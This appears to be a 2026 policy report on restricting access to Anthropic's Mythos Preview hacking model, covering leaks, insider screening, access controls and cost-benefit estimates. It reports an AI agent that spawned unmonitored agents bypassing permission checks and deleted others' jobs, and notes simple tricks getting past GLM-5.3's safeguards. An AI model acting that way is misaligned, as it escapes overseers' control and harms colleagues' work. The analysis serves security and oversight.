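David Lindner, security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had chosen about 40 companies, but he thought thousands of people across them probably had access. He was right about the scale, though the known leak came through a contractor rather than one of those companies. Lindner also said that if a random forum could obtain the model, China must already have done so. This is a guess, because the forum's success isn't evidence that a foreign intelligence service also succeeded, though one may well have tried.

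An unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by a route unrelated to the Glasswing partners, although Anthropic had put most of its public effort into choosing those partners. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the access to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a vendor. Developers should therefore count everyone who can reach a restricted model, including people hired to test or label data for it, before describing its release as limited.

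### What Meta couldn't undo

Meta lost much more control over its language model LLaMA in 2023. It announced the model on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through a file-sharing network. The leaker may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one. Meta never publicly identified the person, and the motive is unknown.

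Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the files, but it couldn't remove copies from people's own computers. Within about a week of the leak, programmers had published software that ran the smaller versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop.

| | LLaMA, 2023 | Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders obtained | The weights | Use of a model on the developer's systems |
| Could the developer end their access? | No | Yes |
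| Could it see what they had done? | No | Yes, from its logs |
| Could it repair the safeguards afterwards? | Not on copies people already had | Yes |
| What remained with the outsiders | A working model | Any answers they had saved |

Shutting off a hosted model doesn't take away what people have already learned from it. If the forum's members had used Mythos Preview to find flaws in a hospital's software, they would still have known about the flaws after Anthropic cut off their access. But Anthropic could at least have read the logs and warned the hospital, which Meta had no way of doing.

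The LLaMA leak is good evidence of how fast weights spread, but not of how much harm a leak causes. Nobody has traced a major disaster to it, though LLaMA was far weaker than today's restricted models. In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

### Has any approved user misused a restricted model?

No confirmed case of leaks or misuse by people with access is publicly known at either Anthropic or OpenAI since April 2026. Anthropic's September threat report covers cyberattack cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models in those cases.

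This is consistent with effective screening, but also with misuse that looked too much like approved users' normal work to be detected. A criminal who asks a public model for an exploit stands out, but a dishonest member of an approved red team makes the same request as honest colleagues. Anthropic is also reporting on its own customers, and it released Mythos Preview to its first partners more than four months into the period.

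The lack of publicly known cases is weaker evidence against misuse if cases are less likely to become public. Suppose approved users had misused restricted models five times, and each case independently had a 30% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public had heard of none of them would be 17% (0.7⁵). If each case had a 90% chance of becoming public, that figure would be one in 100,000. Nobody outside the companies knows whether 30% or 90% is more accurate, and a customer that catches its own employee misusing a model has reasons not to disclose it.

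Anthropic has published one large check on people who had access to its models with fewer safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the records of what the classifiers would have flagged. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

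After discovering this, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in those exchanges and look for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found a few possibly dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

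This is better evidence than a lack of reported misuse, because someone searched for it. It suggests that very few people misuse a model just because they can. But the search covered only biology, most of the conversations were short, and Anthropic hasn't shown how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 would have missed. The contractors also had little reason to know that the classifiers were off, so the platforms wouldn't have attracted people who wanted to build a weapon. By contrast, everyone who applies for access to a restricted hacking model knows what it can do.

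Searches can also miss incidents. When Anthropic first looked for hacking tests that had accidentally reached the internet, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing files for the evaluator METR, it came across a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then ran a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

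The wider search makes Anthropic's conclusion much more believable. No comparable search exists for approved users. A developer could search the records it still holds and publish how many transcripts it searched, what it looked for, and how many examples planted to test the search it found. It would have to start soon after the use if records are kept for only 30 days, and it would need customers' help if they hold the data.

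### Lessons from pathogen laboratories

Governments have let selected scientists work with dangerous pathogens for decades, and an insider is suspected in at least one attack. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, had sent the anthrax letters. He had worked at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for about two decades, helped develop anthrax vaccines, and examined one of the letters for the investigators. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

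Part of that evidence is disputed. The FBI matched the spores genetically to a flask that Ivins kept, but a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from. More than 100 people had access to the flask's contents. The Justice Department also relied on other evidence, including Ivins' unusual late hours in the laboratory before the letters were mailed.

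Before it focused on Ivins, the FBI spent years investigating a former scientist at the laboratory, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". The government later cleared him and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million. A developer can also suspect the wrong approved user, so it should be able to suspend access quickly without publicly accusing anyone.

#### The checks that followed

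A 2002 law requires anyone who works with listed pathogens to pass an FBI check. The FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records for each applicant and excludes, for example, people with serious convictions and users of illegal drugs. Laboratories must also register, control who enters and keep records of their stocks.

These checks would probably not have stopped the attack if the FBI was right about Ivins. He had no criminal record, and he kept working with anthrax for years after the law took effect. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history of mental illness and threatening behaviour should have disqualified him. The Army hadn't followed up on the available information about this history.

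Since 2013, laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens have also had to assess whether staff are suitable, both before they start and while they work there. The laboratories must give staff a way to report worrying changes in themselves or their colleagues. These requirements fit the Ivins case better, because people who knew him could see some of the warning signs.

It is still unclear how well any of this works. No American laboratory insider is known to have carried out a similar attack since 2001, but such attacks were extremely rare before then too. In 2009 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended against a national personnel reliability programme, partly because they found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would do harm. They also worried about driving scientists out of the field.

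#### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for developers is that long experience and official approval don't rule out harm. An expert in a trusted role is best able to misuse dangerous material, and colleagues are most likely to notice a change in that expert. A developer that screens someone only once would repeat the Army's mistake.

Records matter as well. Investigators had to consider everyone who had used the flask, because the spores couldn't show who had taken them. Model weights pose the same problem, because a stolen copy is identical to the original, which stays in place. Because pathogens multiply, a thief needs only a small amount, which a laboratory may not notice is missing. When Fort Detrick counted its stocks in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that weren't in its database.

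Hosted models are much easier to track than laboratory samples, because the developer can record who sent each request and shut off an account remotely, while a laboratory can't monitor or disable a vial that someone is carrying.

In other respects a hosted model is harder to protect than anthrax in a laboratory. Stealing anthrax requires getting into a locked room and knowing how to handle it, but anyone with a stolen login can use a hacking model from another country, and the model supplies much of the skill. A restricted model may also have far more users than a high-security laboratory has.

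Medical checks from other fields are poorly suited to screening people with access to these models. Most people with mental illness never hurt anyone, and asking thousands of security analysts for their psychiatric records would be a serious intrusion with little benefit. It would also discourage people from seeking treatment. Developers and employers can instead look at behaviour, such as threats, lies about work or attempts to get around controls.

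### Which controls help in which case

No published data show how much these controls reduce misuse of AI models. The ratings below are judgements based on how each control works.

| Control | Insider who means harm | Careless or curious insider | Coerced or bribed insider | Outsider with an insider's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least access | Limits the damage | Strong | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
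| User caps | Some help | Some help | Some help | Some help |
| Background checks | Some help | Little help | Little help | None |
| Short-lived credentials | Little help | Some help | Little help | Strong |
| Two-person approval | Strong for rare actions | Strong for rare actions | Strong for rare actions | Some help |
| Prompt removal of leavers | Strong for former staff | Some help | Some help | Some help |
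| Protected reporting | Some help | Strong | Some help | Some help |

**Least access** means giving people only the access their work requires. It helps in all four cases because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions. It would also have helped with the contractors who used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. If their platform had been limited to the models they were paid to test, the key they obtained would not have given them access to any others.

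A red team testing security may need exactly the abilities that a criminal wants, and no restriction on those abilities can stop the criminal without also stopping the tester. The developer can still limit which systems the model connects to, who can turn off a classifier, and how many days a project lasts.

**User caps** limit how many people could misuse their access or lose control of it. If each user independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a year, a group of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one case, and a group of 5,000 would have a chance of over 99%. Caps on each customer don't limit the total, however, so a developer with 200 customers of 25 users each still has 5,000 users. A cap that is too tight can also lead people to share logins. If 40 people need the model and only 25 may use it, some of them will share a login, and the developer will no longer be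 able to tell from the logs who did what.

Background checks can find a past conviction or a false employment history, but they don't prevent carelessness and can't predict whether someone will later accept a bribe. Large debts may be a warning sign, though most people in debt are honest.

Checks also have to cover contractors. Outside vendors vetted the 50,000 people on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and The Next Web reports that many had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 someone planning a biological attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The developer should therefore set the vendors' screening standard itself and audit a sample of their records, at least for work on restricted models.

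**Short-lived credentials** work best against theft. If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. That is far better than a key that never expires, but still long enough to write many exploits. A credential that lasts an hour and works only on an approved device is much less useful to a thief. Neither kind of credential would stop a willing insider, who can log in again. In the Mythos Preview case, the contractor could have kept renewing the group's access for as long as the job lasted.

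**Two-person approval** requires a second person to agree before an action goes ahead. It makes bribery harder, because a criminal has to corrupt two people, and it also catches mistakes. Nobody can approve every prompt a red team sends, so developers should reserve this requirement for rare and serious actions such as copying weights, turning off safeguards, opening a new route to the model, or letting in a new vendor. A second reviewer might have asked why a setting meant for internal use was running on contractors' traffic. However, the second person has to understand the request, and someone who approves 200 requests a day will soon stop reading them.

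**Promptly removing former employees' access** takes little effort but is easy to neglect. A former employee may be angry and still have a working login, and a forgotten account is a good target for thieves because its owner won't notice strange activity. The developer usually doesn't know when an approved company's staff leave, but the company does, and it can end their access by closing one account if they reach the model through its central login. Access should also end when someone changes jobs inside the company or a contractor's project finishes. Hurel and colleagues include this kind of time limit in their general principles for evaluators, along with the assumption that someone will eventually break in.

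Protected reporting might have been the most useful control in 2026, but it wasn't really in place. Anthropic found the contractors through an outside tip, not a classifier. Bloomberg's source asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal. Several people in the forum knew about the access from the first day, and at least one of them might have spoken up sooner if there had been a safe way to do so.

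California's whistleblower law protects only some of a developer's own employees, so contracts have to cover everyone else. A developer could let vendors' and customers' staff report to it directly, promise not to punish those who report in good faith, and forbid their employers to punish them. It should offer similar protection to anyone who promptly admits a mistake. An analyst who accidentally posts a key online can limit the damage by reporting it within minutes, but won't if it means being fired. People being threatened need the same assurance, because a blackmailer relies on their silence.

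Rewards for tips about leaks could help with forums like the one that found Mythos Preview, whose members enjoy such discoveries. The developer would need to refuse payment to anyone who had caused the leak, because paying them would encourage more leaks.

### The developer's own staff

A developer's employees can do more damage than its customers because some of them can access model weights, versions without safeguards, and the systems that record misuse. They may also use models that nobody outside the company has. In August, for example, Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it didn't plan to release.

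Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, adopted in May 2025, required two people to authorise access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Weights are very large files, so a limit on outgoing data gives the company time to notice a theft. But the standard was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a government. thezvi notes that Anthropic was still using ASL-3 precautions in August 2026 and thinks this is no longer good enough. This is a fair criticism, because bribing or threatening an engineer is one of the likelier ways for a foreign government to get the weights of a closed model.

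Anthropic also monitors how employees use its models, mainly to catch models that misbehave. Automated systems check much of this use, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases a week. The monitoring doesn't cover every employee or everything that happens on the company's most sensitive computing clusters.

thezvi describes an incident that this gap made worse. An employee whose use wasn't monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without monitoring or permission checks. Staff noticed only because the agents had deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The employee seems to have been careless and nothing more, but someone who meant harm could have used the same gap and taken care not to delete anything.

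Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees. This would make it harder for someone like Ding to copy files unnoticed. No one should be able to turn off or delete the logs alone, since the people with that access are insiders too. Employees must also be able to report safety problems to a regulator outside the logged system, because otherwise the company could use the logs to identify whistleblowers.

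## How is the value of early access weighed against the risk of misuse?

Even strong controls leave some risk that an approved user, or someone with their login, will misuse a restricted model. A limited release is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Anthropic judged that giving Claude Mythos Preview to a few defenders in April 2026 would do so, and there is now enough evidence to check parts of that judgement.

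### How Anthropic decided

Anthropic saw early in training that Mythos Preview would probably be very capable. Before staff used the model widely, the company held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its internal systems, which is a separate risk from misuse by outsiders.

The concern about outsiders came from later tests, in which Anthropic found that the model could discover zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also write working exploits for them without human help. By the launch on 7 April, Anthropic had used the model to identify thousands of such flaws, many of them critical. Because of these findings, the company limited the release to a few partners.

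Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to restrict access to the model. Under the policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misbehaviour by the model itself and the automation of AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model, though it was very unsure of this. The company chose the restriction outside the policy's formal process, which has no threshold for hacking.

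Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, divides risk into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. The same approach would suit misuse by people, but the document excludes intentional misuse. It also excludes harm from use outside the company, because the release was so limited. Anthropic's most detailed risk analysis of the model therefore doesn't cover the danger that led to the restriction. The company explained its concern about misuse qualitatively, and appears not to have published any estimate of how likely misuse was or how much harm it would do.

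### The argument for a head start

Defenders and attackers can both use a model that finds flaws, so it matters who gets it first. If a defender gets access first and fixes a flaw, an attacker who gets access later can't exploit that flaw. A developer can't stop other companies from building similar models, but it can decide who uses its own model first.

Anthropic expected the advantage of early access to be short-lived. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

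Developers have good reason to start with a small group of users, because the first few organisations provide a disproportionate share of the benefit, while every person admitted adds to the risk of misuse. One fix in a web browser protects everyone who installs it, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people.

The argument for early access also depends on defenders finding flaws they would otherwise have missed or found too late, fixing them, and getting the fixes onto people's computers before attackers catch up. Finding the flaws turned out to be the easiest of these steps.

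### What the partners found

In the first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

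The 10,000 figure is the total number of flaws partners found, and Anthropic hasn't said how many outsiders have verified or how many the partners have patched. It had a reason to withhold details, because researchers normally keep a flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the model itself. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, reports that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits, and similar spending on an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had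 showcased.

Mythos Preview's results were even less impressive on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Only one of its five reports described a real vulnerability, and that one was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found issues at a more advanced level than earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so new vulnerabilities are especially hard to find there.

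Epoch AI found much stronger evidence for Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. On an index that combines about 15 cybersecurity tests, the model was around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The model's clearest advantage was therefore in the skill that attackers most need, while defenders could already do much of the searching with public models. This supports keeping the model from the public, but weakens the claim that defenders needed it. A working exploit does still help defenders by proving that a flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms. This matters because people's time is what defenders lack most.

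### How many flaws have been fixed?

The best public figures come from a separate project in which Anthropic scans open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which on 2 November covered everything its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, had found in the previous year, at every level of severity.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
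| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some were probably false alarms. Maintainers had also had little time to act on some recent reports, and a patch protects only the people who install it.

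The 94% confirmation rate is impressive, but it doesn't measure severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 deserved the rating. A few months later, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reported a larger gap in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. If that gap also applied to the partners' 10,000 flaws, thousands of them would be less serious than the headline figure suggests, though the partners know their own software and may have rated its flaws more accurately.

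Garrity also calculated that only 0.8% of Anthropic's findings had been fixed after five months. This is a harsh measure because the total includes every possible flaw, even those nobody had checked. Still, 18 flaws were patched before Anthropic reported them, so the delay made some of its work redundant.

The partners have probably fixed a larger share of their flaws, since they own the code and can assign paid staff to it. Mozilla fixed all 271. Business customers using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, also patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, with a model that was already public. By contrast, some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch.

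When patching is the bottleneck, giving more people a better tool for finding flaws achieves little. Money for engineers who can check reports and write fixes would do more. At launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits still help, because many partners now also use the model to write patches, but someone who understands the software has to review each one.

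A slow rollout also gives attackers more time to learn from the fixes, which open-source developers often publish before the updated program reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim. Releasing many fixes could therefore also help attackers if users are slow to install them.

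### How long did the head start last?

The head start over models that anyone can download lasted between five and seven months. Rival closed models caught up sooner, but their developers could still restrict or monitor how they were used.

| Model | Available | Comparison with Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, closed | April 2026 | 162 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview |
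| GLM-5.3, open weights | By mid-September 2026 | 160 on the same index |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights | November 2026 | Similar to Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. The two seemed nearly equal at first, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because the tests were too easy to reveal a difference. Harder tests later showed that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a large improvement, and Epoch AI noted that both companies were limiting access to abilities at this level.

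Downloadable models matter more for the head-start argument because no one can monitor or withdraw them. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that they lagged frontier models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the lag as preparation time for defenders. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between the scores of closed models released in March and April. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

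Anthropic's own researchers thought the head start had ended by 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI. However, on 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

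That date is a little over five months after the launch of Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, but Kimi K3.1 Pro removed most of the doubt about whether another model had caught up. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos Preview's successor, which had come out in June.

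In one simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is too few attempts to conclude that Kimi is better. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) also reports that each successful attack cost about $42 and that Kimi refused none of the tasks. Nobody was defending the networks, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

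Defenders who joined later had less time. The organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June, which included power, water and healthcare companies, had about three and a half months before GLM-5.3 was available. The usual 90 days for fixing a flaw takes up most of that time. If one of them reported a flaw to a supplier in mid-June, the supplier's 90 days ran out in mid-September, about when GLM-5.3 became available and before many users could have installed a fix.

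### A hypothetical calculation

A developer can estimate the harm that approved users might cause with a simple formula:

Expected harm = people with access × chance of serious misuse per person × chance it is not stopped × harm

As an invented example, suppose 5,000 people have access for a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing the model. Monitoring fails to stop 20% of misuse, and each attack that gets through does $1 billion of damage. The expected number of misuse cases is 0.5 (5,000 ÷ 10,000), and the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 (0.5 × 20%). The expected harm is $100 million, or $20,000 for each person with access.

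Outsiders might also get hold of the model. A 5% chance of a leak that causes the same $1 billion of damage adds $50 million. If monitoring is worse and 50% of misuse gets through, the total doubles:

| | 20% not stopped | 50% not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from approved users | $100 million | $250 million |
| Share per person | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm from a leak | $50 million | $50 million |
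| Total | $150 million | $300 million |

In the first case, the limited release is worthwhile if it prevents more than $150 million of harm, for example if the defenders' work reduces the probability of a $1 billion attack by more than 15 percentage points. With the weaker monitoring, the reduction would have to be more than 30 points. Better monitoring is therefore worth up to $150 million a year in this example, enough to pay for many reviewers.

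The cost per person, $20,000, helps developers decide how many people to admit. The first engineer at a web browser company could easily prevent more than $20,000 of harm, but the seventieth analyst at a company that already has more flaws than it can fix probably couldn't. The true cost of adding someone is higher than $20,000, because the simple formula treats the risk of a leak as fixed, while each new login gives the model another way to leak.

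The harm should include only what the restricted model adds. If an attacker could do the same damage with a model downloaded from the internet, giving them the restricted one adds little harm. The $1 billion figure might have been reasonable in April and far too high by December, after Kimi K3.1 Pro became available.

### Why such estimates are weak

The calculation is less precise than it looks because nobody knows its most important inputs. There is no record of past disasters from restricted models to estimate them from, and even a long safe period would provide little evidence. If 5,000 people used a model for a year and none misused it, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000. That is six times the rate in the example, and would raise the expected harm from approved users from $100 million to $600 million. The developer would need about 30,000 people to use the model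 for a year with no misuse before it could be confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. It would also have to be sure that it had not missed any cases, which no developer can currently show.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes can be. Suppose that 99 of every 100 successful attacks do $1 billion of damage and the remaining one does $100 billion. The average is almost $2 billion, nearly double the figure in the example. A developer that had studied ten attacks would probably have seen only the smaller kind, and would underestimate the average harm by about half.

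The formula also treats failures as independent, but one fault can affect every user at once. Suppose ten approved users misuse a model and each has a 20% chance of getting past the monitoring. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is about 1 in 10 million (0.2¹⁰). But if there is a 20% chance that a single fault has disabled the monitoring for everyone, the probability is 1 in 5. The average number of successful attacks is two in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer. The second case is much more dangerous, because ten attacks at once could overwhelm the people who respond to them. Anthropic has had a fault like this: one wrong setting turned off its biological weapons classifiers across its contractors' platforms for almost a year.

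Misuse can also harm many organizations at once. An attacker who finds a flaw in software that a thousand hospitals use can attack all of them in one night. Patients can't be moved to a nearby hospital if it is also offline, so the total harm is greater than if the hospitals were attacked at different times.

The estimate is still useful for comparing options and for finding the assumptions that matter most. A developer should calculate it with both pessimistic and likely numbers, and be wary of a release that looks good only with the likely ones. The developer should also set some safeguards that don't depend on the estimate, such as a cap on the number of users and a way to shut off the model for everyone at once.

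### Would withholding the model or releasing it to everyone have been better?

Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview to itself. That would have prevented misuse by partners, but not by staff, contractors or thieves. Defenders would have lost several months of work, and rivals would have built similar models anyway. Withholding a model completely makes more sense when defenders can do little with a head start, as with many biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

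A developer can withhold a model and still share some of what it produces. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, so their maintainers got reports without anyone outside the company needing access to the model. It couldn't do this for private code at Apple or Microsoft unless those companies let it see the code.

By August, Anthropic was building the model into security tools that return only finished results, such as patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than letting users direct the model themselves. The argument is persuasive, and such a tool in April might have provided a good part of the benefit at a lower risk. But there was little time to build one, and a narrow tool wouldn't have let Mozilla or Cloudflare discover uses that Anthropic hadn't thought of.

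A general release with safeguards would have reached the small hospitals and volunteer programmers that Project Glasswing left out. Anthropic said on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release, and said again on 2 June that it had not yet developed them. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards a week later, so either the safeguards were closer to ready than those statements implied or Anthropic had decided to accept more risk.

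A public model needs extremely good safeguards because so many people use it. Suppose 10 million people had access in the example above, and the public were no more likely to misuse the model than vetted users. The expected number of attempts at serious misuse would be 1,000 instead of 0.5. To keep the expected harm at $100 million, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99% of those attempts.

A general release with strict safeguards gives many people a useful model without the ability that caused the concern. Those safeguards would also block many defenders, so a general release can't replace access for professionals who need to write exploits. It works better alongside a limited release to those professionals than as an alternative to one.

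### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some critics think events have already disproved the warnings about Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests, and its launch caused no catastrophe. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had been public in April. He expected more attacks, but no sudden change in the level of risk. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, with little public sign of harm.

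Lambert became less sure a few weeks later. In October, developers disclosed so many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and several in GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, someone who can steal files through a flaw in Firefox still has to get victims to visit a particular website.

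Neither the quiet September nor the alarming October settles the question. A wave of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws faster, which is what Anthropic wanted. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had been patching for five months, so its release doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos had been made public in April.

Supporters of the head start shouldn't rely too heavily on that reply, because it can explain any outcome. They can say that the head start worked if there are few attacks and that the danger was real if there are many. It is also doubtful that the head start alone kept September quiet, at least for open-source software, where maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the reported flaws. A more likely explanation is that criminals need time and several other skills to turn a new model into successful attacks.

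### Marketing and trust

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and says that journalists repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. It rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details.

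This criticism is fair about finding flaws, where Epoch AI also thought the model's advantage was unclear, but weaker about exploits, where outside tests support Anthropic. A warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits, but that commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence the company doesn't control.

For each open-source flaw that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can recalculate it to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. There were 7,349 entries on 2 November. The hashes make it hard to rewrite the record afterwards, but they can't show that a flaw is real or serious. The records also have to be consistent, but when Garrity checked, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and its detailed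 ledger listed only 202.

There is no comparable record for the partners' 10,000 flaws, which are the main evidence for the limited release. An independent body could check a random sample of 200 under a confidentiality agreement. If 90% were real, the share among all 10,000 would probably be within about four percentage points of that. The body could also count how many of the flaws had patches that the partners had released and their users had installed by mid-September. That count would be the most direct measure of what the head start achieved, and publishing it wouldn't help attackers find any of the flaws.

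## Who decides which organisations and countries get access?

For the first two months of Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. From June 2026, the US government also influenced access to the most capable American models, usually by request and once by order. An organisation that either of them excludes cannot appeal to an independent body.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

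On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its roughly 50 initial partners. It said that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic didn't present this figure as a minimum for partners or explain how it made the estimate. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

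The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors with few organisations among the first partners. Many were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. Choosing vendors makes sense because one fix can reach all their customers. A company that makes patient-records software for 3,000 hospitals can protect all of them with one patch, while a single hospital with the model would mostly protect itself.

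Counting the people affected favours large organisations, though. Suppose 2,000 water utilities each serve 50,000 people. Together they serve 100 million, but each is small on its own. Anthropic can help them through a vendor if they all run the same control software, but no vendor can fix the problem if each has its own mix of old equipment and custom code. Counting people also gives the same weight to someone whose email address leaks as to someone who loses running water.

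Anthropic knew that Glasswing's 200 partners were far too few, because it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Glasswing would have covered one in 1,000. Anthropic planned next to prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

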